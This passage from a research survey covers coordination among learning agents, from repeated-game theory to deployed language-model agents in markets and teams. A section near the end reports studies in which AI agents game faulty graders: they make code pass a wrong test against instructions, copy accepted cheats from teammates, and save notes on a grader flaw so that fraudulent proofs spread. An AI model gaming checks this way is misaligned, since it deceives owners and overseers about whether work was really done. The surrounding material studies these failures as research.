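*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) reports much better results with newer models and a different procedure. Each model had two hours to write a program to play a game, and could test the program only against copies of itself. The researchers then froze the program and paired it with programs from separate sessions. In all six standard layouts of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, these programs scored higher with strangers than the published scores for network training methods. In one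 layout, ordinary networks scored 194 with their training partners and −30 with strangers, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with copies of themselves and 218 with strangers. In a version of Yokai where players must remember the cards, the same model's programs scored 6.9 with strangers, compared with 5.7 for a small sample of human pairs.

The programs are as fixed as a deployed network's weights, but they can react to events within a game. Some detected when a partner had broken a convention and then tried to establish a different one, which resembles win-stay, lose-shift on a small scale.

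More capable models do not automatically write more compatible programs. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest score with the program's own partner, the more capable models wrote more specialised programs, and the gap between scores with partners and scores with strangers grew. The same models' programs worked better with strangers when that was the stated goal. Shared training data may also have helped, since models trained on the same texts are more likely to make the same choices. It is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts and its programs also did well in two new ones.

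### Strangers who play like people

In most of these experiments, an agent's unfamiliar partners are still similar to it because they come from other runs of the same method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether small differences in code matter by training Other-Play agents for Yokai with 11 competent variants of the same program. Agents averaged 4.89 with unfamiliar partners from the same variant and 4.85 with those from a different one. This is reassuring for developers who have agreed on a method, but it covers only one method and one game.

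Partners who learned in an entirely different way are much harder to play with. Chirra and colleagues compared how Hanabi agents played with bots trained on records of human games and with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. In this comparison, a game scores zero if the players lose all three lives.

| Agents | Training partner or own copy | Other runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot with human conventions |
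|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, ordinary training | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Networks, large randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same model, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Networks guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The networks in the second row play almost perfectly with each other across runs, but they do worse than ordinary networks when paired with bots trained on human games. Their training made them all settle on one way of playing, which differs from how people play. Networks can therefore score almost perfectly in cross-play and still fail completely with other partners.

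The networks in the last row learned by gradient steps like the others, with an added incentive to choose the same actions as a program that already encoded the human conventions. They scored slightly higher with the convention-following bot than the bot scores with a copy of itself. This solution requires someone to identify and write down the future partners' conventions before training starts.

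## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: agents that predict each other

An agent can infer its partner's policy from the partner's actions during play, instead of learning conventions before they meet. Such an agent is no longer an independent learner, because it observes and models the others.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard test, Ann and Bob each decide in every round whether to cooperate, which means giving up 1 so that the other receives 3, or defect, which means keeping the 1. The table lists Ann's reward first.

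| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, cooperating can earn more, because a policy may depend on the history of play. With a discount factor of 0.8, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each player and permanent mutual defection is worth 0.

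### Learning to predict a partner

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave conditions under which players who model each other reach equilibrium play. Each player knows its own rewards, sees every action, and starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the policies the other player might be following. After each round, the player updates this belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying each policy's weight by the probability of the observed action under that policy and then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The player always follows a policy that maximises its expected discounted reward given its belief.

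The main condition is that a player's belief must not rule out what actually happens. Any set of possible courses of play that has positive probability under the players' true policies must also have positive probability under each player's belief. This holds if each player assigns the other's true policy a positive probability, however small, which Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth.

A small weight is enough because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose Bob plays grim trigger, so he defects forever once Ann has defected. Ann gives this policy a weight of 1% and gives the other 99% to Bob tossing a fair coin every round. Since a coin-tosser would not react to her actions, she defects in the first round. Bob cooperates in that round and defects from then on. Each of his actions has probability 1 under grim trigger and 1/2 under coin-tossing, so the odds in favour of grim trigger double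 every round. Its weight reaches 56% after 7 rounds and 99.4% after 14.

Ann can now predict Bob almost perfectly, but by defecting in the first round she has already ended any chance of cooperation. Bob may have acted sensibly too. If he initially thought Ann was equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect, cooperating first was worth 4.5 to him and defecting first only 1.5.

Kalai and Lehrer proved that, under their conditions, the players' forecasts become accurate and their play eventually comes close to that of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. For Ann and Bob, that equilibrium is permanent defection. The theorem does not imply that good equilibria are more likely than bad ones. *Belief Learning*, a survey of this literature, notes that there are usually very many possible equilibrium paths when players are patient. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' initial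 beliefs help determine whether they reach permanent cooperation or permanent defection.

### A belief that nobody tests

In *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (1991), Kalai and Lehrer studied states in which each player best-responds to its belief and further play can only reinforce that belief. The belief correctly predicts the course of play, but it may be wrong about actions the player hasn't tried, as with the consumers who left their power off.

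The prisoner's dilemma can trap players in such a state. Suppose Ann and Bob both play suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. Each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other always defects and a 10% chance that the other plays suspicious tit-for-tat. Both beliefs contain a grain of truth because they give the other player's actual strategy a positive probability.

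Ann could test Bob by cooperating once and then defecting while she waits to see whether he copies her. If he always defects, the test costs her 1. If he copies her, she can go back to cooperating for good, and the whole plan is worth 5.88. The expected value of the test is

0.1 × 5.88 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.31

Never testing is worth 0, so Ann keeps defecting, and so does Bob for the same reason. While they both defect, the two candidate policies predict exactly the same actions, so neither player's belief ever changes. (Each is certain that the other will not cooperate first, so a plan to copy such a move costs nothing, and suspicious tit-for-tat is a best response to the belief.)

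Both players predict each other perfectly and earn nothing. Yet at a discount factor of 0.8, either could earn a discounted total of 7 by cooperating from now on, losing 1 in the first round and gaining 2 in every later round. More patient players would be more likely to escape mutual defection. At a discount factor of 0.8, testing whether the other player will reciprocate is worthwhile if a player puts more than 14.5% weight on suspicious tit-for-tat. At 0.95, a weight of 2.8% is enough.

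The two policies produce the same play as a Nash equilibrium, though they do not form one. If both players instead always defected, whatever the other did, they would observe the same play, and each policy would be a best response to the other. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if players observe each other's actions, play at a subjective equilibrium approximates the play of a Nash equilibrium. Their general argument also replaces the players' responses to situations that never arise in play.

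Observing actions matters because it makes deviations visible. If Ann cooperates unexpectedly, the players are in a situation that would not otherwise have arisen, so we can change Bob's response to it without affecting normal play. If Bob saw only a noisy reward, he would sometimes see the same reward when Ann had defected as usual, so changing his response to that reward would also change normal play.

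Subjective Q-equilibrium has no such guarantee because its agents only need to get the averages right, as the memoryless agent with the alternating partner did. A Bayesian player who gave 1% weight to the true alternating pattern and 99% to coin-tossing would have been 99.4% sure of the pattern after 14 rounds. But Q-learners keep trying every action, so one that remembered the previous round would discover that Bob answers cooperation with cooperation, which Ann never discovers.

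Random exploration can also help agents that model their environment in a more general way. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an idealised agent that predicts its own future rewards and takes a random action at a fixed rate. They prove that, given a grain of truth, the agent can come as close to optimal behaviour as desired in the long run. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic policy can do this in general.

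But their standard compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position. Against grim trigger, a single random defection ends cooperation forever. An agent that then defects in every round is optimal by this standard, even though its own exploration lost it most of the payoff it could have earned.

### Nachbar's objection

Players who optimise may find it hard to meet even the seemingly weak requirement of a grain of truth. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), Nachbar showed that in many repeated games, if beliefs are diverse enough in a certain sense, each player will choose a policy that the opponent was certain they would not choose.

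Matching pennies provides a simple example. Suppose each player believes that the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and initially considers every bias equally likely. After seeing h heads in n rounds, a player predicts heads with probability

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

A matcher who has seen three heads in three rounds predicts heads with probability 80% and therefore shows heads for certain. A later run of tails would make her show tails for certain. Her choices depend on the history of play, but the mismatcher believes she is tossing a coin. He chooses in the same way, so each player has ruled out how the other actually behaves.

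Giving players more sophisticated beliefs does not solve the problem. According to *Belief Learning*, if each player believes that the other remembers at most k rounds, a best response can require remembering more than k. More fundamentally, no belief lets a player predict every possible opponent, because for any forecasting rule the matcher uses, some policy for the mismatcher always shows the side to which her rule assigns the lower probability.

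The survey presents Nachbar's later, more general result as a conflict between three requirements for the set of policies that players consider possible:

- Players learn to predict each other if their policies come from the set.
- The set is diverse, so if it contains a policy, it also contains certain variations on it. The set of all policies with a given memory limit qualifies.
- The set contains a best response to each player's belief.

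In large classes of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy all three.

The coin-tossing belief does better in the prisoner's dilemma because the players' behaviour is consistent with it. Against someone who cooperates with a fixed probability, the best response is always to defect, which means cooperating with a fixed probability of zero. But the belief leaves out reciprocity, so both players defect forever.

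According to *Belief Learning*, the objection limits the beliefs a theorist can justify as sensible, but it doesn't prove that play fails to converge. Some learning rules violate the third requirement and still converge in many games. Players whose beliefs satisfy the first and third requirements also reach equilibrium play, but they must have ruled out some policies that a diverse set would include. It is as if they had partly coordinated before the game began, which independently built agents may be unable to do.

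Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to learn to predict optimal play, not every policy in the set. With this weaker requirement, learning and optimising are compatible in many of the games to which Nachbar's result applies, including coordination games.

Another reply is to drop the fixed initial belief. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young model players who each hold a hypothesis about the opponent's policy and nearly best-respond to it. They frequently test the hypothesis against the opponent's recent actions and adopt a new one if it fails. This resembles a satisficing rule, except that a player is satisfied with a prediction instead of a reward. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, an online essay, suggests using partial models, which describe some features of the opponent's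 behaviour and leave the rest open.

### Predicting one's own actions

The players so far treat their own choices as separate from the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this separation. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Two agents may be similar because they run on the same base model, for example, or because they independently found similar solutions to the same task.

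This can make cooperation worthwhile even in a single round. By this way of reasoning, Ann's expected gain from cooperating instead of defecting is

3 × [ P(Bob cooperates | Ann cooperates) − P(Bob cooperates | Ann defects) ] − 1

If she thinks Bob is 90% likely to choose the same action as she does, the difference in brackets is 0.8 and her gain is 1.4. Cooperation is better whenever the difference exceeds 1/3. If she considers the two choices independent, the difference is 0 and she defects.

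Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. Ann's choice has no effect on Bob's, so defecting earns her 1 more whatever he does. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. If Ann and Bob are identical programs in identical situations, they will both earn 2 or both earn 0, so learning that she cooperates is better news. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view, arguing that agents are part of the world and that an agent that ignores its similarity to others will predict them less accurately.

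Meulemans and colleagues define two new types of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs about the universe, including itself and how its actions correlate with those of others. An embedded equilibrium uses the true similarities between the agents instead. Mutual cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium of either type, although it is never a Nash equilibrium. They prove that their agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth.

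The beliefs that support cooperation may still be false. Suppose Ann cooperates in every round because she thinks Bob would probably defect if she defected, but Bob would cooperate regardless. Because she never defects, she never learns that she is wrong. Here an untested belief sustains the better outcome, unlike in the trap where both players defected. If Bob cooperates because he makes the same mistake about Ann, their false beliefs benefit them both.

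A grain of truth is especially hard to guarantee here, because an agent's set of possible universes must include one that contains the agent itself and its beliefs about that set. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even if those programs consult the device. It can answer at random when any definite answer would make itself wrong. In matching pennies, for instance, a definite prediction of heads would lead the mismatcher to show tails, but neither player can exploit a 50% prediction.

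Their idealised agent considers all computable universes and gives more weight to simpler ones. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because similar agents can share code. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such an agent always sees some connection between its own policy and its environment. But the connection may be too weak to justify cooperation, which in Ann's game requires a difference of more than 1/3. No real computer could carry out the agent's calculations exactly. And awareness of similarity doesn't always help actual models, as GPT-5.2's results in the pet game showed.

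### Networks that adapt during play

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary training can produce agents that recognise and adapt to their partners. They trained neural networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network saw the full history of the current game, so it could change its behaviour during a game even though its weights stayed fixed until the next training update.

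Each network played half of its games against another learning network. In the other half, its opponent was a simple fixed policy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The network had to infer what it was facing from its opponent's actions alone.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was a standard independent policy gradient method. The other, their own, is closer to the embedded agents described above. A network learns to predict the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, including its own actions. It then uses simulated continuations of the game to estimate the value of each action, and chooses actions with probability proportional to

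(predicted probability of the action) × e^(β × estimated value)

where β controls how strongly the values count. If the network predicts that it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, β is 1, and cooperating is worth 2 more, then the probability of cooperating rises from 50% to 88%. The network next trains on the games that result, so its predictions catch up with its improved behaviour.

In experiments with 10 random starting points, networks trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other. But they ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed policies from training or gave the networks a description of their opponent at the start of each game. Cooperation therefore depended on the networks having to work out whom they were playing.

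The proposed explanation is that adaptable agents can be extorted. Suppose Bob cooperates half the time after Ann cooperates and never after she defects. Each time Ann cooperates, she lowers her reward in that round by 1 and raises her expected reward in the next by 1.5, so over a long game her best response is always to cooperate. She then earns 0.5 per round on average while Bob earns 2.5. But if both play Bob's policy, they soon defect forever and earn 0. Each would then do better by cooperating more.

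Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained a network against only the fixed policies, and it learned to find a good response to its opponent within a game. They then froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one and got a larger share of the rewards. Finally, they paired two networks that had learned extortion and continued training both. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, both within games and from one training update to the next.

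These results are limited by the use of small networks, one simple game and a fixed length of 100 rounds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both players defect throughout in every Nash equilibrium, because defecting is best in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, and considered this adequate for networks of this size. A more capable network might learn to defect near the end, and cooperation could then break down in earlier rounds too.

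Agents can also learn to cooperate without inferring anything about their partners if they learn at different speeds. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulated 2,500 players taking simultaneous gradient steps. Each policy consisted of two numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after it defected. When every player had a learning rate of 0.2, they all learned to always defect. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 but still averaged 0.2, the players learned a generous form of tit-for-tat and earned nearly the highest possible total reward.

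In these simulations, players first stopped forgiving defection. The outcome then depended on how many of them still reciprocated cooperation, and slow learners had kept more of their initial tendency to do so. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, then cooperating more pays off against a partner when

b × r > c

where r is how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. This is the same condition as for Ann's single-round choice, where b was 3 and c was 1. There, r measured how far her choice was evidence about Bob's. Here, it measures how far her choice influences what he does next.

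### Language models that infer a partner's policy

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, adapts Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to language models that have had no extra training for the game ("zero-shot"). Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose a best response to their full belief, whereas a language model's output is partly random. Kang therefore assumes that a model samples one policy its partner might be following, with probabilities given by its current belief, and best-responds to that policy.

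This costs little once the model is fairly sure of its partner. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and discounted totals scaled to the same range, the expected loss compared with a best response to the full belief is at most

1 − (sum of the squared probabilities of the candidate policies)

If the model gives 90% to one policy and 10% to another, the loss is at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most about 0.02.

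Sampling can also correct players' false beliefs. In the trap described earlier, Ann would assume in about one round in ten that Bob was playing suspicious tit-for-tat, and would therefore cooperate. If Bob kept to that policy, he would cooperate in the next round, and she would learn that he was playing it.

Kang proves that play eventually stays close to the play of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof for agents that sample in this way relies on several assumptions.

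- All actions are public. In the basic version, the rewards are also known. An extension covers agents that learn their own average rewards from noisy private observations.
- Each agent considers a finite menu of policies for its partner, and the menu includes the partner's true policy.
- As play continues, the agent becomes certain of the true policy or of others that would call for the same decisions.
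- The agents carry out the long-term plans they select.
- The game is not of a type for which Norman found that learning and optimising conflict.

The last assumption requires that at least one player can commit to one action in advance, let the opponent best-respond, and still get at least the reward they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize it. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition because both rewards are 0. Matching pennies does not, because a player can secure 0 by reacting well to the opponent's policy but would lose 1 after committing to heads or tails.

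The result depends mostly on the assumption about the menu, which brings back part of Nachbar's problem. Each agent's partner also samples from its beliefs and best-responds, so the partner's behaviour depends on its own menu and on the whole history. A menu of simple rules such as tit-for-tat may not contain that policy. Kang follows Norman in requiring accurate predictions only for play that occurs, so agents need not predict correctly in situations that never arise. But this does not explain how independently built agents would come to have each other's policies on their menus.

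Kang also proves a weaker result, that agents who predict only their partner's next action and respond to it eventually play an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, so accurate prediction one step ahead leaves both agents worse off than if they had cooperated.

Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, play five repeated games under three procedures. In the first, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning turned off. In the second, it predicted its partner's next action before choosing. In the third, it named a likely policy for its partner, and the system then simulated several policies of its own against that policy and used the best.

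Each combination of game and procedure had 20 runs. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, after which it had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. The table gives the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which play in the prisoner's dilemma matched an equilibrium. The "cooperative target" in the table was the strategy of cooperating unless exploited, punishing exploitation for three rounds, and then forgiving.

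| Measure and information about rewards | Direct choice | Predict next action | Infer policy and simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, rewards known | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative target, rewards known | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Any equilibrium, rewards learned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative target, rewards learned | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |

The rows for any equilibrium count both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as successes, so they are a poor measure of how well the agents did. The target rows are more informative, and the other four games had a similar pattern. With known rewards, agents that inferred a policy followed the target at least 99.5% of the time in every game, and the other procedures never did. When agents had to learn their rewards, those that inferred a policy followed the target 73–79% of the time, compared with 0–15% for the others.

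In the tests of the cooperative target, however, the prompt described the target and told each agent to expect its partner to follow it. Kang presents this as a test of whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they have favourable beliefs. By that standard, the procedure worked very well. But the agents did not have to discover the plan. The comparison also does not isolate better reasoning by the model, because the successful procedure simulated and ranked its options as well. Both agents were copies of one model with matching instructions and menus. Agents from different developers might expect different policies from each other, and these tests do not show how they would correct the mismatch.

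## Language-model agents at work together after deployment

Both agents in Kang's experiments had information about every action and the kind of game they were in. Agents that companies deploy usually have less information. Such an agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, to carry out a task for its owner. It has access to the messages, files, offers and prices that other agents produce, but rarely to their instructions and almost never to their weights, so it has to judge them by their output.

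### Two ways for behaviour to change

The model's weights stay fixed during a task, as they did for the Hanabi networks, but the agent's behaviour still changes with its context, the text it works from. This text includes its own earlier steps, messages from others and any notes it has saved. Behaviour also changes, more slowly, when the developer retrains the model. Every agent that runs on the model may then behave differently, including those that were doing well.

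| | Within a task | Between versions |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The agent's context and saved notes | The model's weights |
| Who judges the result | An automated check, a platform, another agent or the agent itself | The developer |
| On what signal | Passed tests, accepted work, completed sales | Evaluations and feedback from many users |
| How often | After every step or task | Perhaps every few months |

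An agent is supposed to satisfy its owner, who may see only the end result. *BazaarBench* (2026), a safety test for marketplaces run by agents, therefore separates sales that the platform records as complete from sales that met the user's constraints. An agent that relies on the platform's record could stop searching after buying the wrong thing.

Neither new model versions nor changes in behavior between messages match the policy revisions in the satisficing theorems very well. If a policy is the full rule that maps an agent's history to its next action, it stays the same until the developer releases a new version. Each version then resembles an exploration phase, but developers don't release on a common schedule, and they judge average performance over many users instead of one agent's best response to its current partners. The search would also be slow, since the 50 phases of the two-state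 simulation would take more than 12 years at four versions a year. If a policy is instead an agent's current behavior, it can change after every message, and there is no period in which the other agents' policies stay fixed.

New model versions can change how agents work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a computer game in a shared code repository. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of code changes but merged few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference.

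These comparisons don't show what the developer was responding to when it retrained the models, and newer versions don't always coordinate better. In the pet game described earlier, Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option, showing the pet, far less often than GPT-5.2 did. A partner who had adapted to the older model would have had to adapt again.

### How cheating spreads through a team

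Changes within a task can be much faster. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that could pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading, a behavior called reward hacking. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making its code pass.

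Most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automated check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

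Vaid planted cheats in the record to test whether exposure caused the copying. With one accepted cheat in view, GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. The 94% figure therefore describes one susceptible model, not language models in general.

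Vaid offers two explanations, that acceptance works as permission and that the record supplies a method. There is evidence for both. Adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the agents saw the same code. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked best before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% if it was marked as accepted.

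Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On one problem, a single planted cheater raised the cheating rate to 11% in the next round and 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

Vaid measured how often agents cheated over a few rounds, which does not show whether these teams settled into a bad equilibrium. The agents were hardly playing a game with each other, because an honest solution failed and a successful cheat passed whatever the teammates did. If the reward is for acceptance, cheating was the best response from the start, even for lone agents, yet 93% of those did not cheat. If the reward is for following the owner's instructions, honesty was the best response, and the teams moved away from equilibrium. Under either reading, the teammates'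 work changed what the agents did without changing their rewards.

The pattern resembles the growing group of imitators in the proof for symmetric games, where an unsatisfied agent copies a satisfied one. But here a faulty check provided the signal of satisfaction, so imitation led agents away from what their owners wanted. Seeing six honest teammates fail also raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even though there was no cheat to copy.

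The cheating partly carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats entered a permanent memory or the next version's training data.

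Something similar has happened without planted cheats. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that were proving theorems. One found a flaw in the grader and saved a note of it in its memory for future runs. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good technique. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

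### Conventions from meetings in pairs

Calling the outcome an equilibrium is easier to justify when agents are rewarded for matching each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the choices and results from its last five interactions, but its prompt did not mention a population.

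With all four models tested, the whole group came to use the same letter, usually within 15 rounds, where a round has as many interactions as there are agents. In a version with two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents behaved very close to win-stay, lose-shift after their first interaction. An agent that had matched kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time.

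By itself, that rule could keep a mismatched pair swapping letters forever. But after two failures in a row, the Llama agents became less predictable and began to favour M. An agent that had played Q and then M chose M next 55% of the time, and one that had played M and then Q chose it 85% of the time. If one of each met, they would have a 47% chance of matching on M and a 7% chance of matching on Q. Agents with no history showed no clear preference, so testing the model alone on its first choice would have missed this bias.

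Once everyone uses the same letter, an agent that switched alone would lose points, so each convention is a Nash equilibrium of the single interaction. Agents can keep to a convention without understanding their situation. An agent that mistook its successive partners for one person would still predict them correctly, because they all choose the same letter. Because all letters are worth the same, the experiment cannot show whether such groups would find the better of two unequal equilibria.

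These agents may also move away from a state that is an equilibrium under the rewards. Some Llama 3.1 groups started in full agreement on the less favoured letter and drifted to the other one without outside pressure. In other groups, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

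Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined this instability more systematically. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. They recorded each model's choice probabilities in every state and then simulated large populations from the resulting tables. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k. In a very large population,

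speed of x_k = Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j) − x_k

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. A resting point is a set of shares at which all these speeds are zero, and it is stable if small disturbances die out.

For most models and word pairs, large populations always converged on the same word. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000. But large Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more" never settled, because both points of full agreement were unstable, even though each was an equilibrium under the rewards. The tables also show that the agents' rule stayed fixed and only their memories changed, so the populations that converged in behaviour did so without any agent revising its policy in the theorems' sense.

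Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made the different objection that the naming game is a well-known experiment, so the models may have been reproducing a result from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model plays it from memory, and that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models.

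Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested part of this with 12 open-weight models. Ten formed conventions in most runs, apparently because every agent saw the same list of names and tended to make the same first choice. With the list shuffled separately for each agent to remove that shortcut, seven of the eight models tested still converged every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. So the agents did adjust to some extent, though a shared starting preference contributed much to their agreement. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so list order is unlikely to explain their results.

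Bin Tareaf also found that details with no bearing on the rewards could strongly affect behaviour. Presenting an agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence reduced one model's rate of convention formation from 90% to zero. A theory based on rewards alone would not predict this effect.

### Markets of buying and selling agents

In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers and a colleague simulated a market in which agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searched for suitable restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. It didn't know in advance who could meet the request or at what price, and the businesses' agents didn't know the customer's budget. A purchase was worth

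value of the request − price

if it met every requirement, and minus the price otherwise.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total for customers. With a more realistic search tool, more choice led to worse purchases. Going from three search results to a hundred cut the total by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

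The agents also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as "satisficing with the first acceptable offer". This is satisficing in Herbert Simon's sense, but it doesn't meet the ε-satisficing test. Suppose a meal is worth $20 to a customer, the first offer is $12 and a second offer of $9 arrives a minute later. An agent that accepts the first offer at once gains $8 and never sees the offer that would have gained it $11.

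Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could come to compete on response speed instead of quality or price. This is a sensible prediction of how profit-seeking businesses would react, but the simulation didn't test it, because the market was static and neither side learned from past sales. The experiment measured one side's behaviour against fixed opponents, and an equilibrium claim also needs evidence of how the other side would respond.

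In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100 and could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the goods changed hands. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

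Opus, the stronger model, earned $2.68 more per item than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is a lot when the median price was $12. But owners rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

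Owners who can't see such a shortfall have no reason to replace their agents. Their satisfaction, like that of the aspiration learners who got used to losing, is poor evidence that an agent was close to a best response. But a sample of so few people could easily have missed a modest preference for the better model.

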